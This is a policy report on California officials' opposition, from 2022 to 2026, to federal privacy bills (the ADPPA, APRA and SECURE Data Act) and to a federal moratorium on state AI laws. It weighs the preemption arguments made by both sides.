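# California's opposition to federal preemption of its privacy and AI laws

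## California's privacy law and the first federal bill to override it, 2018 to 2023

In 2018 California became the first state to adopt a general consumer privacy law. Since 2022 the state's privacy regulator, governor, attorney general and leading legislators have opposed federal bills that would override that law, and since 2025 they have also opposed federal limits on state AI laws. They generally say they want a federal privacy law, but they object to preemption, the rule that a valid federal law displaces state law on the same subject to the extent Congress intends.

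### Floors and ceilings

Congress can write a federal law as a floor, which states may exceed, or as a ceiling, which they may not. *Preemption and Privacy Law* (2025), a Congressional Research Service report, contains examples of both.

HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, sets a minimum standard. More stringent state health privacy laws remain in force, so California could write a medical privacy law that also applies to health apps and employers.

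In *CSX Transportation v. Easterwood* (1993), a woman whose husband died when a train hit him at a crossing sued the railroad under state law, arguing that the train was going too fast and that the crossing's warning devices were inadequate. The Supreme Court held that federal speed limits "covered" the subject of train speed and left no room for a stricter state standard. Her claim about warning devices was not preempted, because the federal manual on signs and signals did not cover that subject. The Court explained that federal law covers a subject only if it substantially subsumes it, and that merely relating to the subject is not enough.

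Most federal privacy laws are floors, and California's officials lean on that history in nearly everything they write to Congress.

### What California's law contains

Under the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 (CCPA), residents can see the personal information a business holds on them, have it corrected or deleted, and stop the business from selling it or sharing it for targeted advertising. They can opt out with an opt-out preference signal, a browser setting that sends the request to every site they visit. Businesses also have duties that apply even when the consumer does nothing. For example, they may collect, use and keep only what they reasonably need for the purposes they have disclosed, and may not obtain consent through deceptive screen designs, according to a letter to Congress from the state regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency's *H.R. 8413, The SECURE Data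 Act* (2026). Individuals can sue only over data breaches and depend on public enforcers for other violations.

In November 2020, more than 9.3 million Californians, roughly 56 percent of those voting, approved Proposition 24, which strengthened the CCPA and created the California Privacy Protection Agency (known as CalPrivacy since late 2025). The agency writes regulations, audits businesses and brings administrative cases against them. Its audit power follows a European model, as its executive director told Congress in the agency's *American Privacy Rights Act Discussion Draft* (2024). The agency began enforcing the CCPA in July 2023, a job it shares with the attorney general.

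Proposition 24 also limits the state legislature. Lawmakers can amend the CCPA by a simple majority, but only if the amendment is consistent with the law's purpose and furthers it. They can strengthen its protections but need voter approval to weaken them. The agency calls this limit a floor too, so it can be confused with a federal floor, which would bind every state rather than just California's legislature.

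The Delete Act of 2023 regulates data brokers, companies that gather and sell information about people they have no direct dealings with. Brokers must register with the agency every year and disclose whether they collect certain sensitive data, such as precise location, and whether they sell or share data with buyers such as law enforcement or foreign actors. A resident can send a single request for all registered brokers to delete the resident's data, after which they may not sell or share new data about that person. A broker that cannot verify a request must treat it as an opt-out from sale. The agency opened its tool for these requests, the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), in January 2026, and over 280,000 people used it in the first few months. The Delete Act was passed after the 2022 federal bill was introduced, but it is a large part of what the agency has defended since.

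### Who speaks for the state

A statement from "California" can come from several places. The five-member board of the California Privacy Protection Agency takes formal positions by public vote. The agency's executive director signs its letters to Congress, and its staff write the analyses behind them, so a letter is not a decision of the board. In 2022 and 2023 the director was Ashkan Soltani, a privacy technologist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency. Governor Gavin Newsom and Attorney General Rob Bonta are elected and do not answer to the agency. The legislature's interventions in 2022 were letters from Assembly Speaker Anthony Rendon and from a group of state senators.

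### The American Data Privacy and Protection Act

On July 20, 2022, the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA) 53 to 2. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, H.R. 8152* (2022), the bill would have let companies collect and use only the data they reasonably needed to provide what a customer had asked for, or for one of seventeen listed purposes. Companies would have needed consent before passing sensitive data to third parties, and could not have aimed targeted advertising at people they knew to be under 17. Earlier bills had stalled over whether to preempt state privacy laws and whether to let individuals sue. The ADPPA would have done both, giving businesses one national law and individuals a right to sue starting two years after enactment.

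The bill would have preempted any state law "covered by the provisions" of the bill or its regulations. The Supreme Court had interpreted the same verb, "cover," in the train case. The bill exempted sixteen categories of state law, including general consumer protection laws and data breach notification laws.

The agency's deputy director for policy, Mahoney (2022), concluded in *Analysis and Recommended Agency Position on Federal Legislation, H.R. 8152* that the bill sought to preempt nearly all of the CCPA, along with the state's registry of data brokers. Californians would keep their right to sue over negligent data breaches, and the state's rules on employees' and students' data would stand. The agency could also enforce the federal law in the same manner as the CCPA, but Mahoney doubted the value of this power because the state legislature might first have to authorize it and California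 arguably could not recover the penalties.

Some of the losses Mahoney listed were concrete. California bars companies from asking a Californian who sends an opt-out signal to verify their identity. The ADPPA would have required authentication, and Mahoney feared that hundreds of businesses would message the person asking for confirmation. California's law also requires risk assessments from any business whose data processing poses a significant risk, while the federal bill would have required them only from the largest data holders.

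Mahoney also wrote that the bill would remove "the current opt out of automated decision-making," meaning a right to refuse decisions made by software about things like jobs or credit. No such right was in force. Proposition 24 had directed the agency to write regulations creating one, and in April 2024 Soltani was still describing the agency's rules on automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT) as drafts. The ADPPA therefore threatened California's power to create the right.

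### The officials' objections in 2022

The California Privacy Protection Agency first raised preemption with the House subcommittee in June, in *California Pre-emption in the American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (2022). Newsom, Rendon and Bonta all sent letters the day before the committee vote, and nine other attorneys general joined Bonta's. Newsom (2022) acknowledged that the bill would extend protection to hundreds of millions of Americans, many in states without robust privacy laws, but asked for an exemption for California's laws.

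The California Privacy Protection Agency's board met on short notice on July 28 and took three 5–0 votes, according to the agency's *Transcription of Recorded Board Meeting* (2022). It voted to oppose the ADPPA as drafted. It also voted to oppose any bill that, in the staff's judgment, would broadly preempt the CCPA, offer much weaker protection, stop Californians from strengthening their law or seriously compromise the agency's authority. The third vote let staff support a federal bill that either did not broadly preempt the CCPA or created a true floor for every state.

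Jon Pincus, a technologist from Washington State, objected to the "or" and asked the board to change it to "and," which would have ruled out a deal that spared only California. The board kept "or" to give staff flexibility, but informally told them to keep both conditions in mind. Its formal position therefore still allowed the kind of carve-out Newsom had requested nine days earlier.

Chair Jennifer Urban made the argument that has held up best. She said that even if the ADPPA were the strongest possible law when it passed, a later Congress could weaken it, whereas Californians had voted for a law their own legislature could not weaken. They would lose both that guarantee and the power to add protections. This argument does not depend on which law is stronger today. Board member Lydia de la Torre asked whether anyone had compiled a list of the state and local laws the bill would displace.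 Mahoney did not believe anyone had a complete one.

Soltani made the case to House leaders Nancy Pelosi and Kevin McCarthy on August 15 in the California Privacy Protection Agency's *H.R. 8152, The American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (2022), and copied the leaders and members of both chambers. Soltani wrote that the bill offered a "false choice," a phrase board member Chris Thompson had used at the meeting, because Congress could give rights to everyone else without taking strong rights from Californians. Soltani also called the preemption clause an anomaly, since federal privacy laws such as HIPAA, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act on financial data and the Fair Credit Reporting Act let states adopt stronger protections.

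The credit reporting law is a poor example. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress amended it in 1996 to preempt state rules on a list of topics and avoid a patchwork, although appeals courts have read that provision narrowly. A ceiling in federal privacy law in 2022 would not have been the first, though it would have been unusual and far broader than this one.

In a press release that month, the California Privacy Protection Agency (2022) quoted Soltani on the end of *Roe v. Wade*, which had made sensitive personal data potentially incriminating. The bill's supporters had a decent answer on abortion, because California had just barred companies from handing over data for other states' investigations of abortions lawful in California. The state had put that rule in its penal code, where the ADPPA would not have preempted it.

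### The case for the bill

That answer comes from *Will California be the death of national privacy legislation?*, which Brookings published late in 2022 and which is the fullest statement of the supporters' case. Only California, Colorado, Connecticut, Utah and Virginia then had comprehensive privacy laws, so residents of other states stood to gain a great deal. Forty-eight public interest groups urged Pelosi to move the bill forward, warning that failure could delay progress for years.

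People on California's side conceded much of this. Alastair Mactaggart, who led the campaign for Proposition 24, told the board there was "a lot to like" in the bill for much of America. Tom Kemp wrote in *Big Tech Wolf in Sheep's Clothing?* (2022) that the bill would raise protection in every state without a privacy law and in many that had one. By 2025 he was running the agency, The Record reported.

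Supporters also argued that the bill would leave Californians better off. Jon Leibowitz, a former FTC chair, told the board that the bill was far stronger than California's law, citing its civil rights protections, rules for children and right to sue. Soltani replied that in the staff's expert opinion it was not. Three advocacy groups compared the two laws on 25 points and found the ADPPA stronger on 14, the CCPA stronger on two and the rest roughly equal. All three groups favored the bill, and a count like this gives a minor definition the same weight as a right to sue. Some of the differences are less open to dispute, however. The CCPA exempts nonprofits and any business that grosses no more than $25 million, handles data on fewer than 100,000 people and earns less than half its revenue from selling or sharing data. The ADPPA would have set baseline duties for all of them.

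The supporters' sharpest criticism of the CCPA was that it let companies set their own limits, because a business only had to keep its data use proportionate to purposes it had chosen itself. In October 2022 the state agency proposed a regulation tying those purposes to what consumers would reasonably expect, and that rule is now in force. This helps California's argument more than the supporters', because the agency fixed the weakness without waiting for Congress, which a federal ceiling would have prevented. Even Brookings acknowledged that the CCPA might adapt better to new technology.

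As for people in other states, California again argued that the choice was a false one, because everyone would gain if Congress passed the same protections as a floor. This is right as a matter of law, and HIPAA shows that a federal floor works, but whether Congress would have passed one is much less certain. The bill's sponsors had traded preemption for the right to sue, and the committee had already rejected an amendment to let states go further, although all of its California members supported it. Brookings predicted that the bill would die if Pelosi insisted on exempting laws like California's.

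Pelosi, who represented San Francisco, publicly sided with the state's officials, and the bill died. LegiScan's *American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (2022) lists its last action as placement on the House calendar on December 30. The warning from its supporters proved partly right. Congress has still not passed a general privacy law, and people in more than half the states have no comprehensive state law either. But other states acted faster than its supporters had implied, and by April 2026 the agency could name twenty besides California with comprehensive laws.

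### The joint letter of February 2023

The committee scheduled a hearing on a national privacy standard for March 1, 2023, and observers expected it to reintroduce the ADPPA. The day before the hearing, Newsom and Bonta (2023) wrote to congressional leaders together with Soltani. They urged Congress to pass the ADPPA without a preemption clause and no longer asked for a carve-out. Removing the clause would have protected every state's laws, and the request aligned the governor with the broader of the board's two alternatives.

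Their main example was medical privacy. Because HIPAA lets states set stricter rules, California could amend its medical privacy law in 2013 to cover commercial health apps, such as a fitness app that stores a user's diabetes diagnosis. A federal law that preempted the states, they wrote, would be "frozen in time" until Congress updated it. They also asserted that the ADPPA could pass without overriding state law, but gave no evidence. The committee's leaders were not persuaded, and their next attempt, the American Privacy Rights Act of 2024, also had a preemption clause.

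## The privacy agency against the federal privacy bills of 2024 and 2026

In April 2024 Democratic Senator Maria Cantwell and Republican Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired their chambers' commerce committees, released a draft of the American Privacy Rights Act (APRA). The draft would have barred states from adopting or enforcing any law "covered by the provisions" of the act, with numerous exceptions, according to Thompson Coburn's *Fifteen Attorneys General Ask Congress Not to Replace State Privacy Laws* (2024). The 2022 bill had used the same words.

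### The American Privacy Rights Act

Ashkan Soltani, still executive director of the California Privacy Protection Agency, signed a letter to the House committee on April 16, the day before a hearing on the draft. He wrote that the draft would eliminate nearly every provision of the CCPA and the Delete Act, along with the agency's own authority. The FTC would take on new duties, but businesses that followed an FTC-approved compliance plan would have a safe harbor from some enforcement. Soltani added that these plans might defeat the purpose of a single national law, because consumers could face hundreds of procedures for handling requests if every business had its own.

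The draft's list of sensitive data left out sexual orientation, union membership and immigration status, all of which California protects. The draft also exempted inferences from public information unless they revealed something on the list. If a business had guessed from a man's address and social media posts that he was gay, it would not have had to show him the guess, correct it or delete it. The CCPA requires businesses to do so, because California's attorney general has interpreted the law to cover such inferences.

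Soltani also objected that the draft would block California's rules on ADMT, which the agency was still writing. His letter gave the example of a proposed right to keep one's personal information out of the training of these systems. The agency dropped this proposal before adopting the rules in 2025, which weakens the example. The broader objection still holds, because California might never have been able to write the final rules under the APRA. Smalley (2026), in *California privacy agency director Kemp to leave after two-year tenure*, describes those rules, which cover automated decisions, risk assessments and cybersecurity audits, as the most comprehensive in the country.

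Soltani wrote that a preemptive federal law could freeze protections for thirty years. That is plausible, since Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) in 1998 and was still debating its first major revision in 2026. But the FTC has updated the regulations under COPPA in the meantime, so protections under a federal law can change somewhat without new legislation.

The agency's board discussed the APRA at a public meeting that spring. Consumer Watchdog's *Privacy Agency Talks Specter of Federal Preemption* reports no vote on the bill, and the staff did not need one because the board had given them standing instructions in 2022. Chair Jennifer Urban said California's voters "voted for a floor under those protections to keep them strong" and that Congress should do the same. Alastair Mactaggart, by then a board member, had found a lot to like in the 2022 bill, but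 he called the APRA "sort of a wolf in sheep's clothing" and worried about loopholes.

On May 8 Attorney General Rob Bonta and 14 other attorneys general wrote to congressional leaders. They objected mainly that the draft would nullify 16 comprehensive state privacy laws, according to Regulatory Oversight's *State AG Coalition Opposes Current Federal Privacy Legislation* (2024). Advocacy groups made a similar case in June in *Local, State, and National Advocacy Concerns with APRA’s Approach to Preemption* (2024), but acknowledged that the bill had significant anti-discrimination provisions.

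McMorris Rodgers introduced the bill as H.R. 8818 in late June, and Soltani signed a second letter on June 26, the California Privacy Protection Agency's *H.R. 8818, The American Privacy Rights Act of 2024* (2024). The bill improved on the April draft by letting people ask all data brokers to delete their data at once, a change Soltani credited to the influence of the Delete Act. It also required businesses to honor a universal opt-out, but gave the FTC years to work out the details. Soltani estimated that this could delay the protection for about a third of the US population, who already had it or soon would under state law. In April he had said that the draft would remove the agency's authority, but in June he wrote more mildly of "limiting existing privacy enforcers."

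Soltani's strongest point in June was that if Congress had passed the ADPPA in 2022, California probably could not have passed the Delete Act a year later.

H.R. 8818 also contained an update of COPPA that would have extended some protections to teenagers. The committee had paired children's online safety with general privacy since April, when it held one hearing on both. Soltani wrote to the committee about that hearing but took no position on the children's provisions or the pairing in either of his letters. At the same spring meeting, the board voted unanimously to support a California bill requiring consent before a business sells the data of anyone under 18. Its support depended on the bill still applying only when the business actually knows the person's age. Some privacy groups feared that without this condition companies would collect more data to check ages.

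The committee canceled its vote on H.R. 8818 on June 27, and the bill died when that Congress ended. In an interview for *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (Quinlan, 2026), privacy lawyer David Saunders attributed the failure of some past bills to lawmakers from California and other states who opposed preemption. His explanation fits 2022 better than 2024, when Republicans controlled the House and their leaders objected to letting individuals sue.

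### The SECURE Data Act

Representative John Joyce of Pennsylvania and ten other Republicans introduced the SECURE Data Act in April 2026. It would let people correct and delete their data and opt out of its sale, of targeted advertising and of profiling for decisions with legal effects. Companies would need consent to process sensitive data. The bill would preempt state privacy laws but, as Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026) notes, would not let individuals sue. The ADPPA had offered a right to sue in return for preemption.

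The preemption is also broader, because it would reach any state law that "relates to" the bill's provisions. The Supreme Court explained in the 1993 train case that a law can relate to a subject without covering it. In Bloomberg Government's *California Agency Girds for Fight Over Federal Data Privacy Bill* (2026), Daniel Solove, a privacy scholar at George Washington University, said that under a broad reading, the bill could preempt hundreds of laws in California alone.

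Tom Kemp, Soltani's successor, signed the California Privacy Protection Agency's letter of April 27. Much of it repeats the objections of 2024, but several are new:

- Businesses would have no duty to honor opt-out preference signals, which twelve states now require. The Commerce Department would study the signals for three years instead. In California, browsers must offer them from January 1, 2027.
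- DROP, the state's data broker deletion tool, would lose its legal basis.
- A business could charge for, or ignore, more than two privacy requests a year from the same person. Kemp pointed out that stalking victims and people whose data has leaked may need to make more.
- Businesses would not have to assess the risks of their data processing, and states could not make them do so.
- Any business that broke the law would get 45 days to fix the violation. Some state laws have a similar cure period that expires after a few years, but this one would be permanent.

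These complaints are more serious than those of 2024, because most of them concern rights and duties already in force. The H.R. 8818 letter was partly about the years it would take to get a universal opt-out, whereas the SECURE Data Act doesn't require one.

On June 2 Bonta, Kemp, 15 other attorneys general and Hawaii's consumer protection office sent a letter to congressional leaders. They found more gaps in the definitions. Health data would count as sensitive only if it disclosed a diagnosis, so a company could process a list of someone's symptoms without consent. The right to opt out of profiling would apply only to "solely automated" decisions, so a company could avoid it by giving a person a minor role in the decision. State attorneys general could sue under the federal law but could not collect civil penalties.

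The California Privacy Protection Agency and its cosigners also warned that the bill might override laws that hide judges' home addresses, protect medical information or require notice of data breaches. They cited Supreme Court decisions that read "relates to" broadly, but also *Dan's City Used Cars v. Pelkey* (2013), in which the Court let a state-law claim proceed despite similar wording. Preemption of these laws is less certain than preemption of the CCPA and the Delete Act, which regulate the same things as the bill and would be much harder to save.

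Bloomberg Government's *California Among a Dozen States Opposing Federal Privacy Bill* (2026) calls the signers a coalition of Democrats, though a Republican governor chose New Hampshire's attorney general. Texas, Utah and Tennessee, whose privacy laws the bill would also displace, did not sign. Kemp had hoped to win over Republicans because he feared the bill could pass on a party-line vote. In May he planned a trip to Washington to lobby lawmakers who had opposed preemption of state AI laws or supported privacy laws in their own states. He said many members of Congress did not know that tools like DROP existed and might "raise the ceiling a bit" if they learned about them, though he would still object to any ceiling.

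Urban took a firmer position at a board meeting in late April, saying "we cannot support any law that has a broad preemption provision in it." Taken literally, this goes further than the board's 2022 vote, which let staff support a bill that overrode other states' laws but spared the CCPA. However, it was a statement by the chair, not a new vote.

### One deletion request under three laws

Under the Delete Act, a Californian can send one request through DROP asking every registered data broker to delete the data it holds on her. A broker that files location records under a phone's advertising ID, with no name attached, may be unable to verify that the records are hers. It must then treat her request as an opt-out and stop selling or sharing them. Brokers have faced penalties for ignoring such requests since August 2026. Smalley reports that, according to Kemp, each DROP user has forced more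 than 200 deletions on average.

Under the APRA draft of April 2024, a consumer could have sent all brokers a single "Do Not Collect" request, but according to Soltani, the brokers could have kept and sold the data they already had. The draft also capped some penalties on brokers, such as those for failing to register, at about $10,000 a year. H.R. 8818 would have let a consumer make a single deletion request, but it lacked California's fallback for requests that a broker cannot verify.

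Under the SECURE Data Act, a Californian could look up brokers in a federal registry, which would list the categories of data they collect and link to their privacy policies. She would then have to work out which brokers had her data and contact each one. For a typical DROP user, that would mean more than 200 requests. Brokers keep acquiring new data, so she might have to repeat her requests, and after two in a year a broker could charge her or refuse. If a broker ignored her, the state privacy agency could not step in. Attorney General Rob Bonta could, but the broker would have 45 days to comply and would owe no civil penalty in the state's case.

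### Do federal privacy laws usually set floors?

In both 2024 letters, Soltani cited the same three precedents as in 2022: HIPAA, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act. Gramm-Leach-Bliley is as good an example as HIPAA, because it provides that a state law does not conflict with it merely by protecting people more.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act is a poor example of a federal baseline that states can build on. The section that Soltani cited, 15 U.S.C. 1681t, begins by preserving state laws that are consistent with the federal one, but it then bars states from regulating several subjects, including what a credit report may contain, the duties of companies that supply data to credit bureaus, and the sharing of information between affiliated companies. Soltani's letters name the California Financial Information Privacy Act as a state law that builds on the federal baseline,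 but in *American Bankers Association v. Lockyer* (2008) a federal appeals court held that the federal law preempted some of the California law's limits on sharing between affiliates and left the rest in force.

Kemp's 2026 letter repeats the mistake by listing the credit reporting law among at least ten federal privacy statutes that do not stop states from adding protections. It omits Gramm-Leach-Bliley, which is a better example. The joint letter of June adds COPPA, which is less clearly a floor than HIPAA because it bars state liability that is "inconsistent" with the federal rules, and whether a stricter rule is inconsistent is open to dispute. Other federal laws clearly do block stricter state rules. The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, for example, overrode a stricter California law on unsolicited email before it could take effect.

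The agency is right that federal floors are the usual practice, but it overstates how consistent that practice is. Most of the precedents also concern a single industry or kind of record. They show that businesses can operate under a federal floor with stricter state laws on top, but not that Congress must write a general privacy law the same way.

Congress may also soon change one of the precedents, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. In March 2026, the agency's Maureen Mahoney wrote to members of the House Financial Services Committee to oppose a rewrite of the act that would largely override state privacy laws for financial institutions. Congress was still considering a rewrite in August, according to PYMNTS's *Congress Considers Overhaul of Federal Financial Privacy Law, But There’s a Catch* (2026).

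On children's privacy, Congress seemed to be moving toward letting states set stricter rules. On June 22, less than three weeks after the hearing on the SECURE Data Act, the Republican chair and senior Democrat of the House Energy and Commerce Committee announced a deal on the KIDS Act, a package of online safety measures. Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids’ internet safety bill* (2026) cites a person close to the talks as saying that the package would include privacy protections for children, a data broker registry and a floor for state laws. If that is accurate, the committee's leaders do not object to floors in principle, at least in a narrower bill.

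### The cost of differing state laws

Supporters of the SECURE Data Act say a single standard would be cheaper to follow. More than 100 state and local chambers of commerce urged Congress to advance the bill, and *US Chamber Statement for Record on the SECURE Data Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) praised its "uniform national standard." Companies told Bloomberg Government that the standard would save them billions of dollars.

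The US Chamber of Commerce has often said that a patchwork of state laws would cost the economy $1 trillion, including $200 billion for small businesses. The figures come from a 2022 study by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that favors preemption. The study projected what businesses would pay over ten years to comply with other states' laws if states across the country passed their own. It did not measure what existing laws cost or estimate what people would lose if Congress replaced strong state laws with a weaker federal one.

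The agency's main reply, in Soltani's letter of June 2024, is that Proposition 24 tells it to work with other regulators toward consistent rules, and that following California's regulations does not cause a business to break another state's. Soltani noted that some companies had promised to extend California's protections to customers across the country, as Microsoft did in 2019. Opt-out signals are a good example of this consistency, since a website that can recognize a signal from a Californian can recognize the same signal from people in the other eleven states that require websites to do so.

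This answers the claim that state laws conflict, but not the claim that they are expensive. A company still has to pay someone to read twenty laws and track their amendments, even if it can comply with them all. Microsoft can absorb that cost more easily than a small firm can. Ashli Watts, head of the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce, told the June hearing that small businesses were struggling with the differences, according to IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026). But many small businesses fall below the CCPA's thresholds. For example, a Kentucky retailer with $10 million in revenue and a few thousand Californian customers normally would. Neither side has published a good estimate of what the existing differences cost firms of that size.

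Supporters have a stronger argument when they discuss people with no privacy rights, because even a weak federal law would give many of them more than they have now. Representative Gus Bilirakis, who chaired the hearing, counted 22 states with privacy laws. Residents of the other 28 would gain rights to delete their data and opt out of its sale. The protection would be fairly weak, since a company could collect whatever it reasonably needed for any purpose it had disclosed. Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, testified that few people read those disclosures and that no consumer can change them.

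California's officials again answer that a federal floor would help the same people. CalPrivacy's *The California Privacy Protection Agency Opposes Federal Legislation* (2026) quotes Kemp as saying that a strong federal law "is worth pursuing," and Bonta called federal action "essential" in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Leads Coalition in Opposing Federal Legislation* (2026). As in 2022, they are right that Congress could pass a floor, but they say less about whether it would. The case for accepting a ceiling has weakened since then, however. The ADPPA would have given Californians a right to sue and some protections stronger than their own. It is hard to find anything comparable in the SECURE Data Act.

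### Where the bill stands

The SECURE Data Act has not come close to passing. LegiScan's *US HB8413* (2026) lists no action since the bill was referred to committee on April 21. In September, Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, told Quinlan that the chance of a comprehensive privacy law passing in 2026 was "vanishingly small." The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027, but he expects it to shape the next Republican proposal. In May, he had described the bill as a negotiating position and suggested that Congress might amend it to preserve California's privacy agency.

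Kemp announced in November that he would leave the agency, so someone else will respond to the next bill. By then more than 600,000 Californians were using DROP, about twice as many as in June. On December 4 the agency opened public comment on new regulations for opt-out preference signals (CalPrivacy, 2026).

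## State officials against federal limits on state AI laws, 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 House Republicans proposed to stop states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. Unlike the federal privacy bills, the proposal included no federal rules to replace the state laws. They put this moratorium in the budget bill that became the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, alongside $500 million for modernizing federal computer systems with AI.

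### What the moratorium would have blocked

The House passed its version of the moratorium on May 22. The Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025) reproduces the text, which would have barred state and local governments until 2035 from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. States could still have passed such laws.

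The definition of an automated decision system covered any process derived from machine learning, statistical modeling or data analytics that produces a score, classification or recommendation to "materially influence or replace" human decisions. This went well beyond what most people call AI and would include ordinary credit scoring.

The bill made two exceptions. One covered any provision whose violation carries a criminal penalty. The House added this exception shortly before the vote, according to IAPP. The other covered laws that make AI easier to deploy, as long as they impose no substantive requirements on it. A requirement could stand if federal law imposed it, or if a generally applicable law imposed it equally on other systems that do the same job.

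Lawyers disagreed about how many state laws the second exception would protect. According to an IAPP analysis, it could spare technology-neutral laws on civil rights, consumer protection and privacy. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, an advocacy group, told The Markup (2025) that it was reasonable to think California could keep enforcing its privacy law, but that nobody could "count on the fact that courts will see it this way." Her caution was justified because the text joins the exception's conditions with "and." Read literally, it required a law to meet all of them, including having the promotion of AI as its primary purpose and effect, and no privacy law meets that condition.

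Most of the CCPA might not have needed the exception, because a right to delete one's data is not obviously AI regulation. Courts also tend to presume that Congress did not mean to preempt state law. R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* suggests that courts might therefore have applied an ambiguous text only to laws directly about AI.

### Would the rules on automated decisions have survived?

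The agency's rules on automated decision-making technology apply when a business uses software to replace, or substantially replace, human judgment in decisions about a person's job, housing, credit, education or health care. The business must tell the person beforehand, in many cases offer a way to opt out, and explain on request how it used the software. The rules were still drafts when the House voted. The agency's board adopted them in July 2025, and businesses have until January 1, 2027, to comply.

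The moratorium would almost certainly have made these rules unenforceable. They regulate software that replaces human decisions, which the federal definition covered, and the agency enforces them with fines, so the exception for criminal penalties would not have protected them. The best argument for saving them is that they do not single out AI. A business that rejects applicants with a simple fixed formula has the same duties as one that uses a neural network. A court might have accepted that argument if it read the exception as IAPP did, but not if it read the exception literally.

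Senator Maria Cantwell similarly judged in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* that state privacy laws would mostly survive, but that states could no longer enforce the laws' provisions on profiling and risk assessments where AI was involved.

Early in 2025, state legislators and business groups asked the agency to narrow its draft rules, and in April Newsom wrote to the agency with similar concerns about cost and scope. In May the board removed targeted advertising and the training of AI systems from the drafts, and limited the rules to software that replaces human judgment rather than assisting it. The agency was therefore defending its rules against Congress just after the governor had pressed it to weaken them. His criticism was compatible with that defense because he objected to how the agency proposed to use its power, not to the state having it.

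### The letters of May and June 2025

Kemp wrote to the leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee on May 12, the day before the committee approved the moratorium. His letter, the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Budget Reconciliation Bill* (2025), argued that the moratorium would overrule California's voters, who had instructed the agency to write the ADMT rules. Congress has the power to overrule them, so this objection is political rather than legal. Kemp also objected that the moratorium had nothing to do with the budget, which mattered because any senator can challenge a non-budgetary provision in a reconciliation bill.

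In June, Senate Republicans rewrote the moratorium as a condition on money from a federal broadband program, from which California expected about $1.9 billion. Kemp signed a second letter on June 23 with Bonta and the attorneys general of Connecticut, Delaware, New Jersey, Oregon and Vermont. In the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Budget Reconciliation Bill* (2025), they opposed any undue limit on state AI laws, whether Congress imposed it by preempting the laws outright or by "conditioning federal funds on compliance with federal policy."

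They also wrote that the Senate text would "prohibit all states" from enforcing their AI laws. This overstated the effect, because a state could have kept enforcing its laws by giving up the federal money. The amount at stake was disputed. The Senate later softened the condition, but MultiState's *Congressional AI Moratorium Faces Legislative Hurdles as States Push Back* describes a continuing debate over whether states could still lose access to the larger fund.

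All six attorneys general who signed the June letter were Democrats, but in May Bonta had joined about 40 attorneys general from both parties in a similar letter, according to Hayek's *California AG Urges Senate Not to Override State AI Regulations* (2025). The Senate removed the moratorium in July by a vote of 99 to 1.

### The case for state AI laws

The June letter is the officials' fullest argument. Its signers claimed that AI is already harming people, that no federal law would replace the protections Congress removed, and that state laws are consistent enough for companies to follow.

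Their evidence of harm was weak. They wrote that employers' software can reveal that a worker is pregnant or help a company watch for union activity. For the second example, they cited a 2020 news report about Whole Foods, which had scored its stores by how likely their workers were to unionize. California's ADMT rules concern decisions about individuals, so they probably would not have covered this scoring. Bonta gave better examples that November, including deepfake scams and chatbots that engage in sexual roleplay with children.

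The signers also warned that millions of Americans could lose rights "they already enjoy." They listed 17 states as already letting people opt out of important automated decisions. California was not on the list because its rules were unfinished, but Californians could still lose other protections. Cantwell's examples include a state law that requires social media platforms to remove sexually explicit deepfakes.

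The attorneys general and Kemp had a much stronger argument when they called it "highly unusual" for Congress to preempt states without a corresponding federal law. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the moratorium by saying it created "a single national standard for AI," as Hayek reports, but the text contained no standard for AI companies to meet. There is some precedent, since Congress barred new state taxes on internet access in 1998 without creating a federal tax, though that ban did not remove anyone's protection against harm. Supporters could answer that ordinary laws against fraud and discrimination would still apply to AI, but that reply would be weak unless courts adopted IAPP's reading of the exceptions.

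The officials argued that state laws were consistent by citing privacy laws, when they should have addressed AI laws. They called state privacy laws "remarkably consistent" and pointed to a consortium through which privacy regulators from seven states coordinate their work. State AI laws are newer and more varied. Colorado had passed a law against algorithmic discrimination, Utah required some businesses to disclose that a customer was talking to an AI, and several cities had banned software that sets rents. MultiState's *Which Laws Would the AI Moratorium Block (If It Survives)?* (2025) counted 1,064 AI bills across all 50 states that year.

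That count overstates the problem, because most bills never become law. McDermott Will & Emery warned in *House Budget Reconciliation Bill Would Delay State AI Regulation* that overlapping requirements would make compliance difficult, but acknowledged that only a handful of states had regulated AI. Still, California and its allies were asking Congress to trust that AI law would develop as privacy law had, and in 2025 it was too early to know whether it would.

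Lutnick also argued that "50 different state laws" were causing chaos and that American companies needed one standard to stay ahead of foreign adversaries. Kemp and Bonta replied that California has the world's fourth-largest economy and, by the governor's count, 32 of the top 50 AI companies. Those figures are good evidence that technology companies can thrive under a strict privacy law. Most of the AI laws had not yet taken effect, so the figures are poor evidence about those laws, and Lutnick could not show that the laws had slowed anyone down.

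### SB 1047 and SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53, state senator Scott Wiener's law on the most powerful AI models, on September 29, 2025. It came out of a disagreement between the two over Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047. Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024, saying it overreached and applied stringent standards to basic AI functions, according to the United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute. Wiener calls SB 1047 a liability law and SB 53 a transparency law.

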